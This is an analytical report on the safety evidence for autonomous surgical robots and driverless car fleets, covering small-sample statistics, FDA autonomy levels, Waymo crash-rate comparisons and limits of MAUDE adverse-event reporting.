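The researchers also compared SRT-H with one expert surgeon. The robot moved less and more smoothly but took about 41% longer, partly because the team ran it slowly so that people could intervene, according to Krieger. For this comparison, the team modified the robot's instruments to make the motions without clipping or cutting, so that the surgeon could work on the same tissue. The comparison therefore covers only movement and cannot show whether the robot's patients would do better than the surgeon's.

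*SutureBot* (2025), a paper on robotic stitching, notes that SRT-H's tasks need much less dexterity than suturing. It also criticizes researchers for mostly reporting whether a robot finished a task and having no agreed way to measure its precision. Precision matters for clips too, since a robot can finish the task and still leave a clip poorly placed.

### Living animals

SRT-H was tested on removed gallbladders, which do not bleed or move with breathing. It still performed well when the Johns Hopkins team used red dye in place of blood, but dye does not keep flowing from a cut vessel. The wrist cameras were too bulky for the ports used in keyhole surgery. Krieger said in July 2025 that tests on living pigs would come next.

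A Chinese company, Shanghai MicroPort MedBot, reported such an operation that December. According to Quast's *No Hands on Deck*, its Toumai robot removed the gallbladder of a living pig using an AI model the company had trained on 23,000 recorded operations. The robot completed 88% of the steps at the first attempt and the rest after real-time corrections, according to both Quast and Firstpost's *China's AI robot pulls off complex surgery on pig* (2026). Quast notes that the company had not published a peer-reviewed paper. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether the failed first attempts were missed grasps or badly aimed clips.

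Better evidence came from eye surgery in January 2026. Bian, Deng and Li tested ARISE, a robot that makes injections under the retina and into its veins. In tests on removed pig eyes and living animals, all 48 injections succeeded, 16 at each of three kinds of site. Positioning errors were about 80% smaller than with manual surgery and 55% smaller than when a surgeon steered the robot. An injection is a much narrower task than a gallbladder removal and depends more on steady movement.

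The Chinese University of Hong Kong reports that researchers in Hong Kong had a robot hold back tissue, pick up gauze and clip a blood vessel in a live animal. MedTech Spectrum, a trade publication, says the animal was a single pig of about 30 kg and the robot ran in a "supervised autonomy safety mode".

Other headlines describe robots that a surgeon controls. Surgeons remotely controlled the humanoid robots that operated on live pigs in July 2026, according to UC San Diego. UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Research Leads to World’s First Robotic-Assisted Cataract Surgery* (2025) reports that a surgeon at a console performed the first robotic cataract operations on people. According to ESCRS's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery*, that system now uses AI to identify tissue and help guide its arms, so it may become more automated.

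No one seems to have published a trial of a robot like SRT-H or Toumai on a human patient yet. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, reports no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI in people. Jacobs writes in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns* (2026) that AI-trained robots have removed gallbladders without direct human intervention. This is accurate only for pigs, and SRT-H did only one stage of the operation.

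### Sample sizes and the human injury rate

The rule of three is too rough for samples this small. The exact 95% upper limit on the failure rate p after n straight successes comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For SRT-H's eight gallbladders this gives the 31% mentioned earlier, whereas the rule of three would give 38%.

| Experiment | Successes | Highest plausible failure rate |
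|---|---|---|
| Toumai, living pig | 1 of 1 | 95% |
| SRT-H, removed gallbladders | 8 of 8 | 31% |
| ARISE, each kind of injection | 16 of 16 | 17% |
| ARISE, all injections together | 48 of 48 | 6% |

SRT-H completed 136 steps without a failure, which puts the upper limit on its failure rate at 2.2% per step. At that rate, an operation with 17 such steps would fail 31% of the time, the same limit obtained by counting whole operations. For no more than 3 in 1,000 operations to fail, each step could fail only about once in 5,700 attempts.

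That target is roughly the rate at which human surgeons injure the main bile duct, but that rate is itself uncertain. *Robotic operations in urgent general surgery* reviews 804 urgent gallbladder removals in which a surgeon used robotic assistance. Three patients, each in a different study, had a bile duct injury or leak, a rate of 0.37%. Accounting only for chance, this result is compatible with a true rate from 0.08% to 1.1%. The studies may also have missed some complications, because they reported them in very different ways and followed patients for between zero and six months.

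The 1,000 injury-free operations calculated earlier would show only that a robot injures no more than 3 patients in 1,000, and showing that it is safer than surgeons would take far more. If the robot halved the injury rate to 1.5 in 1,000, a trial would need about 16,000 patients in each of two groups, one for the robot and one for surgeons, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. There are enough patients for this, since US surgeons remove around 700,000 gallbladders a year and the trial would need less than 5% of that number. But it would be unethical to enrol 32,000 people when the evidence comes from eight pig gallbladders. Smaller studies have to come first, and they can only rule out a robot that is much worse than a surgeon.

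### Robots that carry out a planned step

Some robots already cut patients by themselves, though they follow a plan that a doctor has checked. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, searched US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records and found 49 surgical robots that the agency had cleared in some version between 2015 and 2023. They put 42 at Level 1, where the surgeon keeps continuous control, and four at Level 2, where the robot carries out a preprogrammed task. One of the four, AquaBeam, removes prostate tissue with a jet of water once the treatment map is complete.

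Three robots reached Level 3, which means they also generate a plan for the individual patient. TSolution One mills bone for a knee or hip implant while the surgeon watches. Mona Lisa proposes where to take prostate samples and positions the needle guide. ARTAS iX harvests hair follicles for transplants. No robot reached Level 4 or 5.

Other writers assign the levels differently. *Surgery 4.0* puts bone milling at Level 4, along with laser eye surgery, and ZME Science gives SRT-H the same level. Lee and colleagues warn that risk depends on the procedure. A Level 1 robot can do much more harm by tearing an artery than a Level 3 robot does by misjudging a hair follicle.

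The planned procedures all have a target that stays still or that the machine can track. Bone keeps its shape, so a scan taken before the operation remains accurate once the surgeon has matched it to the patient. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon docks the eye to the machine. ARTAS iX instead adjusts for the patient's movements. The doctor can therefore check an irreversible step before it starts, which is much harder when a policy generates its movements two seconds at a time. These robots are weak evidence that SRT-H would be safe in a patient, but they show that surgeons and regulators will accept automated cutting under the right conditions.

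Lee and colleagues found clinical test data for only 19 of the 49 cleared robots (39%), although these included all three at Level 3. FDA documents mentioned machine learning in two robots, where it helped with tasks such as moving the camera and measuring distances. Companies advertised machine learning in three more robots whose FDA summaries did not mention it.

### Safeguards in the operating room

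A no-go zone is a region that the robot's software keeps the instrument out of, much as a barrier function keeps a car away from an obstacle. Some robots enforce limits mechanically, such as Mona Lisa, which positions a stopper for its needle. An engineer can draw the zone for bone on a scan, but a bile duct moves. If a breath shifts the duct by 10 mm, a zone that extends 5 mm around its old position no longer protects it. The software therefore has to keep locating the duct, and the zone is reliable only if the robot recognizes anatomy reliably.

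Recognition software can also provide an independent check before a cut. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Gastric Cancer Surgery* describes programs that outline organs in the camera image, and compares them to systems that keep a car in its lane. The expected benefit in the review is a lower mental load for the surgeon, which is not yet evidence of fewer injuries. A convincing test would measure how often the software mislabels the main duct as the cystic duct in inflamed tissue. Developers should also train the software on different videos from those used to train the robot's policy, so that both are less likely to misidentify the same duct.

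Lee and colleagues report that the more autonomous surgical robots on the market, at Levels 2 and 3, already require the surgeon to review and choose the automated actions. A similar rule for SRT-H would require the surgeon to confirm six clips and two cuts, which would add 40 seconds to the operation if each confirmation took five seconds. The robot already pauses for new clips and tools, but those pauses come too early for a useful check because the surgeon needs to see the jaws around the tube before they close.

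How much this protects the patient depends on how carefully the surgeon checks. Suppose the robot picks the wrong tube once in 100 operations. A surgeon who catches nine of ten such errors reduces the rate to 1 in 1,000. A surgeon who has come to trust the robot and catches only half reduces it to 1 in 200, which is worse than the human benchmark. None of the animal experiments measured how often surgeons catch these errors.

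If the robot cannot continue, the surgeon can finish by hand, which is called conversion. There is clinical evidence for this fallback, but it comes from robots under a surgeon's control. *Implementation of a Robotic Surgical Program With the Dexter Robotic Surgery System* covers 59 gallbladder removals, two of which the surgeons completed without the robot. In one, the robot's arms collided and could not reach an inflamed gallbladder. In the other, the team discovered a liver tumour. Neither patient had a complication during surgery.

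*Single-site robotic cholecystectomy* (Dughayli, Shimunov and colleagues, 2018) compared two surgeons. The surgeon with advanced keyhole skills converted 4% of 102 operations, and the surgeon with basic skills converted 20% of 15, again with no complications.

Those surgeons were already operating when the robot failed and knew exactly where they were in the procedure. Someone who has been watching a robot for half an hour may need time to catch up, as drivers do. SRT-H accepts spoken and touchscreen commands, and its developers are looking at ways for it to signal uncertainty. Nobody had to intervene in any of the eight tests, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether a takeover would have worked. Conversion also depends on manual skill, which surgeons may lose if robots do most of the routine work.

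### The FDA's view and the surgeons' complaint

In *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, Agler (2026), deputy director of the FDA office that covers surgical devices, set out how the FDA sees these trade-offs. Autonomous systems may work more consistently than people, reduce errors due to fatigue, bring procedures to remote places without specialists, and free clinicians for harder decisions.

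Agler first lists the risk that a machine may carry out an error before the user can interrupt it. Other listed risks are that the device fails to adapt to unusual anatomy and that the operator loses track of what is happening. Agler also warns that clinicians may reject a device that is right, or show automation bias by deferring to one that is wrong. A surgeon's approval is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems. The proposed remedies include tests of how people use the device, as well as animal and clinical studies. The presentation gives no figures for how likely these risks are.

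Some surgeons think regulation has fallen behind the technology. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), from a team led by King's College London, proposes new licensing routes, device classes and monitoring rules. According to a summary in epocrates' *AI surgical robots are coming, but regulation isn't ready* (2026), a central complaint is that regulators authorise a device as it is on the day of approval, although an AI system may keep learning afterwards. The team also wants trials to measure both patient outcomes and how surgeons and robots work together. Prokar Dasgupta, a urologist on the team, says human surgeons "must continue to be the chief decision-makers".

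Agler points out that the FDA can move a device into a higher risk class when it gains autonomy, and may then require the manufacturer to prove safety and effectiveness directly. But Lee and colleagues describe how manufacturers can avoid this through "predicate creep". A company can win clearance by showing that a robot is equivalent to an earlier one, so after several rounds of small changes the latest robot may do far more on its own than the first. Lee and colleagues reviewed 49 robots, from those under continuous control to one that mills bone by itself, and the FDA had put them all in the same moderate-risk class.

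Krieger expects surgical robots to gain autonomy a few tasks at a time. The FDA has already cleared a system that moves the camera to follow the surgeon's instruments, and Krieger thinks suction and holding tissue could follow within a few years, well before clipping and cutting. A surgeon can usually correct a badly aimed camera or a loose grip, so hospitals could learn how well people supervise these robots before the robots take on tasks where mistakes can be permanent.

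## Crash records of driverless fleets compared with human drivers

Autonomous surgical robots have done too few operations to compare their injury rate with that of surgeons. Waymo's driverless fleet, by contrast, had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. Comparing its crash rate with that of human drivers requires only crash counts and mileage for both, but the result depends heavily on what counts as a crash.

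*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the insurers' research institute IIHS, examined 372 crashes that Waymo's cars had over about 50 million driverless miles. The researchers judged 308 of these too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. The remaining 64 are 68% fewer than the roughly 203 police-reported crashes that human drivers would have had over the same distance. If the minor crashes were included, Waymo's total would be 83% higher than the human one.

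### Making the records comparable

Until June 2025, companies had to tell the regulator about any physical contact involving a driverless car, even a light scrape. Records of human drivers' crashes come mostly from the police, and many drivers never report a crash. Waymo cites a federal estimate that 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes go unreported. The company therefore focuses its comparisons on crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment, which both sets of records capture more reliably.

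Waymo also adjusts the human rate of injury crashes for underreporting. It uses a national estimate that 32% of these crashes are missing from police records, so it divides the recorded rate by 0.68. This gives 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, compared with 0.67 for Waymo, a reduction of 82%. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%. Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may differ between cities. It does not adjust the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those are probably a little too low.

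A comparison can also understate the human crash rate by counting a collision between two human drivers as one crash but including the miles of both, as national fatality statistics do. If each driver covers 100 miles before they collide, this method gives one crash in 200 miles, although each driver crashed after 100. The average US crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so Waymo uses crashed vehicles per mile for both its own fleet and human drivers.

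The human drivers must also have driven in similar places. Waymo takes the crashes and mileage of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and weights each area by how much its own cars drive there:

benchmark rate = Σ (share of Waymo's miles in area i × human crash rate in area i)

If driverless cars do 80% of their driving downtown, where human drivers have five crashes per million miles, and 20% in suburbs, where they have one, the human benchmark is 4.2 crashes per million miles. Public mileage data are too coarse to adjust the benchmark for time of day in the same way, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. Teoh and colleagues found that 41% of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars do a larger share of their driving at night than human drivers do, the benchmark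 is too low and makes the cars look worse than they are.

### Waymo's results by city and crash type

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Same, human drivers | Difference | Serious crashes, Waymo | Same, human drivers over equal distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | 1 | 9.5 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | 2 | 32.6 |
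| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | 0 | 10.1 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | 0 | 3.6 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | 0 | 1.9 |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 3 | 58 |

Serious crashes are those that killed or seriously injured someone, and the crash counts here are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages. The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on only three events, and an exact Poisson calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of 85% to 99% for the reduction. For injury crashes, with about 183 events compared with 1,024 expected at the human crash rate, the interval is 79% to 85%.

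Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, but the evidence is much weaker for Atlanta than for Los Angeles. At the human crash rate, Waymo's cars would have had about ten serious crashes in Los Angeles, so having none is very unlikely to be luck. In Atlanta they would have had about two, and there is a 15% chance of seeing none even if Waymo's cars are no safer than human drivers.

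Waymo's injury rate is 65% lower than the human rate in Los Angeles and 90% lower in San Francisco. Most of the difference between the two cities comes from the human rate, which is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while Waymo's rate varies little from city to city.

At the end of 2025, after 170.7 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, which again implies three crashes. The total had not risen in the 100 million miles since the earlier count, a distance over which human drivers would have had about 20. Some recent crashes may be missing because they lack a police report, but even five missing crashes would only lower the reduction to 86%.

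The reduction is largest at junctions, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles and human drivers would have had 404. Waymo's cars also had two single-vehicle injury crashes instead of 72, seven with pedestrians instead of 93, nine with cyclists instead of 65, and eight with motorcyclists instead of 43. The reduction is smallest for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 instead of 169, probably because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. The difference in head-on crashes that set off an airbag (nine instead of 13) is small enough that it could be due to chance.

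In September 2026 Waymo used the injury figures to claim that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. It estimated how many crashes had been prevented and assumed at least one injured person in each. About 330 of the 841 come from the correction for crashes that human drivers do not report. "At least" is too strong for a figure that depends on a national estimate of underreporting, though those 330 avoided injuries may well be real.

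### The Insurance Institute's study

Teoh and colleagues used a different method, which needs no estimate of unreported human crashes. They started with the reports companies sent to the regulator for July 2021 to December 2024. They merged duplicates, which reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents, and then removed incidents that happened on private property, happened with the automation switched off, or were not real crashes, such as a car driving over small debris. That left 736 crashes across all companies.

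For each crash, three researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. An airbag deployment always counted as reportable, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene did not. At least two researchers had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted both.

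Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 25 of the "yes" crashes and 39 of the "maybe" ones. Together these make 1.28 crashes per million miles, which is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (confidence interval 60% to 75%). Counting only the "yes" crashes would raise the reduction to 88%.

The judgement is subjective, but it would have to be very wrong to reverse the result. Waymo would match the human rate only if 139 of the 308 crashes that the researchers classed as minor were reportable. A cruder test counts every crash in which the police were involved, regardless of how the researchers classified it. Across all companies, the police were involved in 16% of the "no" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" ones and 68% of the "yes" ones. If the same proportions hold for Waymo's driverless cars, they had about 83 such crashes, or 59% fewer than human drivers.

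Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human rate by 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but by only 35% in San Francisco, where the 25 crashes are consistent with a reduction of anywhere from 4% to 58%. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on two crashes in about half a million miles.

The two studies' results for San Francisco differ so much mainly because they compare Waymo with different human drivers. Teoh and colleagues used drivers across the whole urbanised area, including Oakland, who had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark is higher, at 6.71 (about 4.56 before correcting for underreporting), because it gives most weight to the dense streets where its cars drive. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, Waymo's uncorrected benchmarks are within a few per cent of the institute's. The institute's San Francisco benchmark is probably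 too low, since Waymo's cars drove mostly in the city itself. Even against that benchmark, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer injury crashes, although this figure is based on only five crashes.

### Insurance claims

Insurance claims can also help fill the gaps in police records because, according to Insurance Journal (2023), people report to insurers more often and under more consistent standards than they do to the police. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, by Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, examined liability claims against Waymo over 25.3 million driverless miles. The human baseline came from over 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles, according to Engadget's *Waymo's driverless cars are apparently an insurance company's dream*.

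Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. News Minimalist's *Waymo study shows robotaxi platform outperforms human drivers in safety claims* gives the counts as nine property claims instead of 78, and two injury claims instead of 26. An earlier study covering 3.8 million miles found no injury claims, so its headline reduction was 100%.

Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re did the study together, in what Engadget calls a "non-paid partnership". Four of the six authors also wrote papers on Waymo's crash rates, so the study is not independent of the company. The study measures liability claims rather than crash rates. A driver who runs into the back of a Waymo usually has no claim against it, so liability claims are closer to a count of crashes for which Waymo may be responsible.

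| Study | Miles (millions) | Event | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 | Serious crashes | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Waymo | 271.3 | Injury crashes | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 | Police-reportable crashes | 64 | 203 | 68% (60–75%) |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 | Injury crashes | 14 | 74 | 81% (68–89%) |
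| Di Lillo and colleagues | 25.3 | Property-damage claims | 9 | 78 | 88% (78–95%) |
| Di Lillo and colleagues | 25.3 | Injury claims | 2 | 26 | 92% (72–99%) |

All three studies found that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers, and that the difference is larger for injuries than for crashes in general. The studies cover some of the same driving, so they are not independent. Their agreement makes it unlikely that one method of counting produced the result, but it adds little evidence about how the cars will perform in future.

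### How the mix of crashes differs

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the types of crashes that driverless and human-driven cars had from 2021 to 2024, instead of their crash rates. This doesn't require mileage data, so it covers every company that reports to the US regulator. To make the comparison, Jang used a language model to sort crash descriptions into the categories of a national sample of police-reported crashes.

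Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. The driverless share was 23% to 46% of the human share, depending on which crashes count as reportable. For single-vehicle crashes, it was 19% to 56% of the human share. The language model used to classify crashes matched the companies' coded crash types only 74% of the time. However, its errors could have produced the difference in turning crashes only if it had missed more than half of them, and its errors on single-vehicle crashes made that difference look smaller than it was.

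Turning crashes could make up a smaller share of all crashes without their rate falling, if other kinds became more common. But Waymo's rates fell most for junction and single-vehicle crashes, which fits Jang's results.

Jang also found that driverless cars ran into the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle ran into them from behind. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. There is no sign so far that the difference arises because driverless cars brake abruptly and cause others to hit them. If it did, they should be hit from behind more often than human drivers are. Teoh and colleagues found that this happened 40% less often per mile to Waymo's cars, although the uncertainty interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often.

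The federal data can also mislead because a tow is a poor measure of severity. Companies recover a driverless car that cannot resume driving by itself, even if the damage is slight. A tow truck took away only the driverless car in 791 crashes, and the other vehicle in 159. When Jang treated every tow as a sign of a severe crash, reversing crashes looked ten times as common among driverless cars as among human drivers, but no reversing crashes remained when only tows of the other vehicle were counted.

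### Objections to the comparison

Waymo has an interest in the result, and it chose the outcomes it features, measured the miles and wrote the crash descriptions. The company replies that the crash reports are public, that anyone can download the data, and that journals have reviewed the method, most recently for *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). The institute's study largely resolves the doubt about method, but it still relies on Waymo's mileage figures and crash descriptions.

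Human drivers would have 183 injury crashes in about 48 million miles, so Waymo's rate would match theirs only if the company had overstated its mileage more than fivefold. The crash descriptions are a weaker point. Among crashes in which an airbag deployed, Jang found that 18% seemed unreportable from their descriptions, which never mentioned the airbag even though the company had recorded it elsewhere in the same report. Teoh and colleagues counted every airbag deployment noted in the data, which protects their result against this omission but not against others.

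Another dispute is over which human drivers to compare with driverless cars. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and a driverless car ought to do better than them. Waymo replies that comparing its cars with the average shows how they change the present level of safety, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover. But the size of the gap limits how much the choice can matter. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is 82% below the average, so if careful drivers had half the average rate, Waymo's would still be 64% lower than theirs.

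Limiting the comparison to newer cars makes less difference than one might expect. Waymo (2024) reports that its cars had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than cars from model years 2018 to 2021, many of which brake automatically in an emergency. Taxi drivers might be the closest match, but Waymo says there are no public data on their crashes and miles across a wide range of outcomes. Researchers can still make the comparison for at least some crashes, since Jang cites a 2024 comparison with Uber drivers in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues add that a lower crash rate than human drivers' does not in itself make a fleet "safe".

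Empty cars make injury comparisons with human drivers less reliable, but not crash comparisons, because they have no passengers to injure. Almost half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes in the institute's study involved a car with nobody inside. Jang measured the effect for all driverless cars. Among crashes with a tow, an airbag deployment or at least a suspected minor injury, 28% of the driverless cars' crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. The figure was 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars explain about 42% of the apparent gap in severity.

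That 42% measures the severity of crashes that have already happened, so it does not cut Waymo's 82% reduction nearly in half. In the institute's data, 19% of crashes with an empty Waymo involved a known or possible injury, compared with 45% of those with someone aboard. If the empty cars had caused injuries as often as the occupied ones, the reduction in injury crashes would fall from 81% to roughly 74%. Waymo also replies, convincingly, that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle.

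Empty trips also add traffic, which Teoh and colleagues say could reduce or reverse the safety benefit. Waymo replies that total driving would have to grow by more than 80% before crashes increased. This understates Waymo's case, because at its present injury rate, its cars would have to drive more than five times as many miles as the human driving they replaced before injuries increased.

The exclusion of freeways is harder to answer. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison and plans to publish one later. Its record on city streets is weak evidence of its safety on freeways, where speeds are higher and its cars have repeatedly entered closed lanes. Quartz (2026) reports a related objection from analysts, that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The published rates apply to those roads and may not hold on rural ones.

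Driverless fleets have still driven too few miles to compare their rate of fatal crashes with that of human drivers, as the earlier calculations showed. The institute's study does not change this, because human drivers would have had only about one fatal crash over the 50 million miles it covers.

### Companies that do not publish their mileage

This evidence can't be applied to other companies, and outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for most of them because, according to IIHS, only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues counted ten police-reportable crashes from 2021 to 2024 for Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company. That would be about a quarter of the human crash rate if Zoox's cars had driven 10 million miles in that time, but two and a half times the human rate if they had driven 1 million.

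Cruise, which stopped driverless service in October 2023, had 50 police-reportable crashes, 41 of them in driverless operation. About 35% of its reported crashes were police-reportable, compared with 18% for Waymo. This could mean that Cruise's cars had worse crashes or only that they had fewer trivial ones, and it is impossible to tell which without the mileage.

Tesla's robotaxis had 14 reported crashes in about eight months in Austin, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Fortune (2026) compared these with an estimated 800,000 miles of driving, or one crash every 57,000 miles, and concluded that the cars crashed four to eight times as often as human drivers. A serious weakness of the estimate is that it extrapolates from paid miles, which presumably leave out driving without passengers, while the crash reports include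 cars with no passengers aboard. Leaving out those miles makes the crash rate look too high.

The reports may also include crashes that a human driver would not have reported to the police. If all 14 were serious enough for a police report, Tesla's rate would be about five times the human rate that Teoh and colleagues found for Austin. If only 22% were, as they found across all companies, Tesla's rate would be about the same as the human rate. The higher reporting threshold introduced in June 2025 probably makes 22% too low for Tesla, but with three to 14 crashes and a guessed mileage, Tesla's rate could be almost anywhere between the human rate and five times that rate.

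For months, Tesla kept its descriptions of its robotaxi crashes confidential, so outsiders could not tell what had happened. It later released them for all 17 crashes between July 2025 and March 2026. Electrek reports that a safety monitor was aboard in every crash, and Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that remote operators were driving in at least two. The crashes therefore provide little evidence of how Tesla's software drives without supervision.

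Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run driverless taxis in Chinese cities, where the US reporting order does not apply. There seems to be no public record of their crashes and miles driven that would allow a comparison with Waymo or local drivers.

### Supervised driver assistance

Crash rates for Level 2 systems are not directly comparable with those of driverless fleets, because a human supervises the car and can correct its mistakes. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, as sold to private owners, is a Level 2 system, and company leaders have said it is up to ten times safer than human drivers. Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Safety Data* (2026), a Reuters report, describes two flaws in the comparison. For its own cars, Tesla counted only crashes that set off an airbag, but the US rate it used includes much milder crashes. It also compared its cars with the average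 American vehicle, which is much older and has fewer safety features.

The first flaw alone can make a car look much safer than it is. In Waymo's cities, human drivers have 1.61 crashes with an airbag deployment per million miles, while the institute's human rate for police-reported crashes is 4.06. The two rates cover somewhat different areas and years, but they suggest that comparing a car's airbag crashes with human drivers' police-reported crashes would make a car no safer than average appear about 60% safer.

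Two US senators asked the regulator in June 2026 whether it had checked Tesla's figures. Even with matching definitions and cars of the same age, the comparison would measure the driver and the software together. Drivers may prevent many of the software's crashes if they are attentive but few if they trust it too much, so the combined rate cannot show how the car would perform alone.

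## Injury and malfunction reports from hospitals and factories

Waymo's crash rate is calculated from the number of crashes and the miles driven, but for surgical and factory robots, outsiders usually have only a count of reported injuries and malfunctions. Many of these counts come from passive systems, in which a regulator waits for manufacturers, hospitals or employers to report events instead of looking for them. The best-known passive system for medical devices is the FDA's MAUDE database (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers, distributors and hospitals must submit certain reports, and doctors and patients can submit their own voluntarily.

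### How an injury becomes a report

Suppose an electric arc from a robot's instrument burns a patient's bowel. The surgeon may not see the burn, and the patient may not fall ill until days later. The hospital has to decide whether the instrument caused the burn, the surgeon made a mistake, or the burn was a known risk of the operation. If the staff suspect the instrument, someone has to tell the manufacturer or the FDA. Whoever files the report picks a category, such as "injury" or "malfunction". A researcher who wants to count such burns then has to find the report with a keyword search.

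Cases drop out at every step. Of 100 such burns, staff might notice 80, suspect the instrument in 40 and tell the manufacturer about 20. If a news story about arcing then led them to suspect the instrument in all 80, and they still reported half of the cases they suspected, the manufacturer would hear of 40 burns, twice as many as before, although no more patients had been hurt.

The table below shows three ways in which reports could rise from 20 to 40 a year.

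| | Operations | Injuries per 1,000 operations | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10,000 | 10 | 20% | 20 |
| Next year, with more use | 20,000 | 10 | 20% | 40 |
| Next year, with more reporting | 10,000 | 10 | 40% | 40 |
| Next year, with more harm | 10,000 | 20 | 20% | 40 |

Dividing reports by operations helps to identify when a rise in reports comes from greater use. If reports double because twice as many operations were performed, the rate stays the same, for example at 2 reports per 1,000 operations. The rate would double to 4 if either harm or the share of incidents reported doubled, so it cannot distinguish between the two.

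### Robots steered by surgeons

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues, 2015) found 10,624 MAUDE reports about surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. They covered 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries, 8,061 malfunctions and 1,028 events of another or unstated type. Surgeons steered most of these robots, so the reports provide evidence mainly about instruments, cables and surgical technique, and very little about AI. The figures are old, although a 2026 review, *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, still relies on them.

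In 1,557 reports, a broken or burnt piece of an instrument fell into the patient, and the team usually had to stop and look for it. Arcing and damaged instrument covers account for 1,111 reports and 193 injuries. In another 1,078 reports, which include 52 injuries and two deaths, an instrument did something unintended, such as moving without a command. Staff can recognise an unintended movement when a surgeon is steering because the surgeon didn't command it. They can't make that comparison when a robot chooses its own movements, so they may not realise that it malfunctioned.

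In 2013 the FDA received reports of 58 deaths and 938 injuries, 65% of the 14-year total. But when Alemzadeh and colleagues sorted events by the date of the operation, they found that the rate of injuries and deaths had stayed at around 83 per 100,000 operations since 2007. At that rate, the 996 deaths and injuries reported in 2013 would correspond to about 1.2 million operations, and US surgeons performed only 1.74 million robotic operations in the seven years from 2007. Many of the reports must therefore have been about earlier operations. At the end of 2012 the database contained reports of 539 deaths and injuries, about a third of the number a year later.

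Malfunction reports rose too. Alemzadeh and colleagues suggest that reports of broken instruments rose suddenly because the manufacturer began reporting them differently in 2012 and because of public concern about robotic surgery in early 2013. They assumed that few serious injuries go unreported, since manufacturers must report them by law, but the late reports make that assumption doubtful.

The largest recent analysis, *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery* (Hsieh and Huang, 2025), found 66,651 reports from January 2015 to June 2025, over an estimated 15.9 million operations. That is 420 reports per 100,000 operations, including 55.2 of injuries and 3.1 of deaths. The combined rate of injuries and deaths is 30% lower than in the older study. The robots may have become safer, or the rate may be lower because hospitals abroad report less often to a US database.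 The 15.9 million operations appear to be a worldwide total, while the older study counted only US operations.

The manufacturer's own records suggest how much is missing from MAUDE. Pham (2025), in *AUA 2025*, describes a study of all 1,835,192 operations performed worldwide in 2022 with two da Vinci models. Teams abandoned 0.07% of the operations (about 70 per 100,000) and switched to another technique in 0.05% (about 50 per 100,000). Hsieh and Huang's rates from MAUDE are 2.1 and 21.8 per 100,000. If the definitions match, which is uncertain, MAUDE contains about 3% of the abandoned operations and fewer than half of the switches. The company's data include a reliable count of operations, but the results Pham describes do not include patient injuries.

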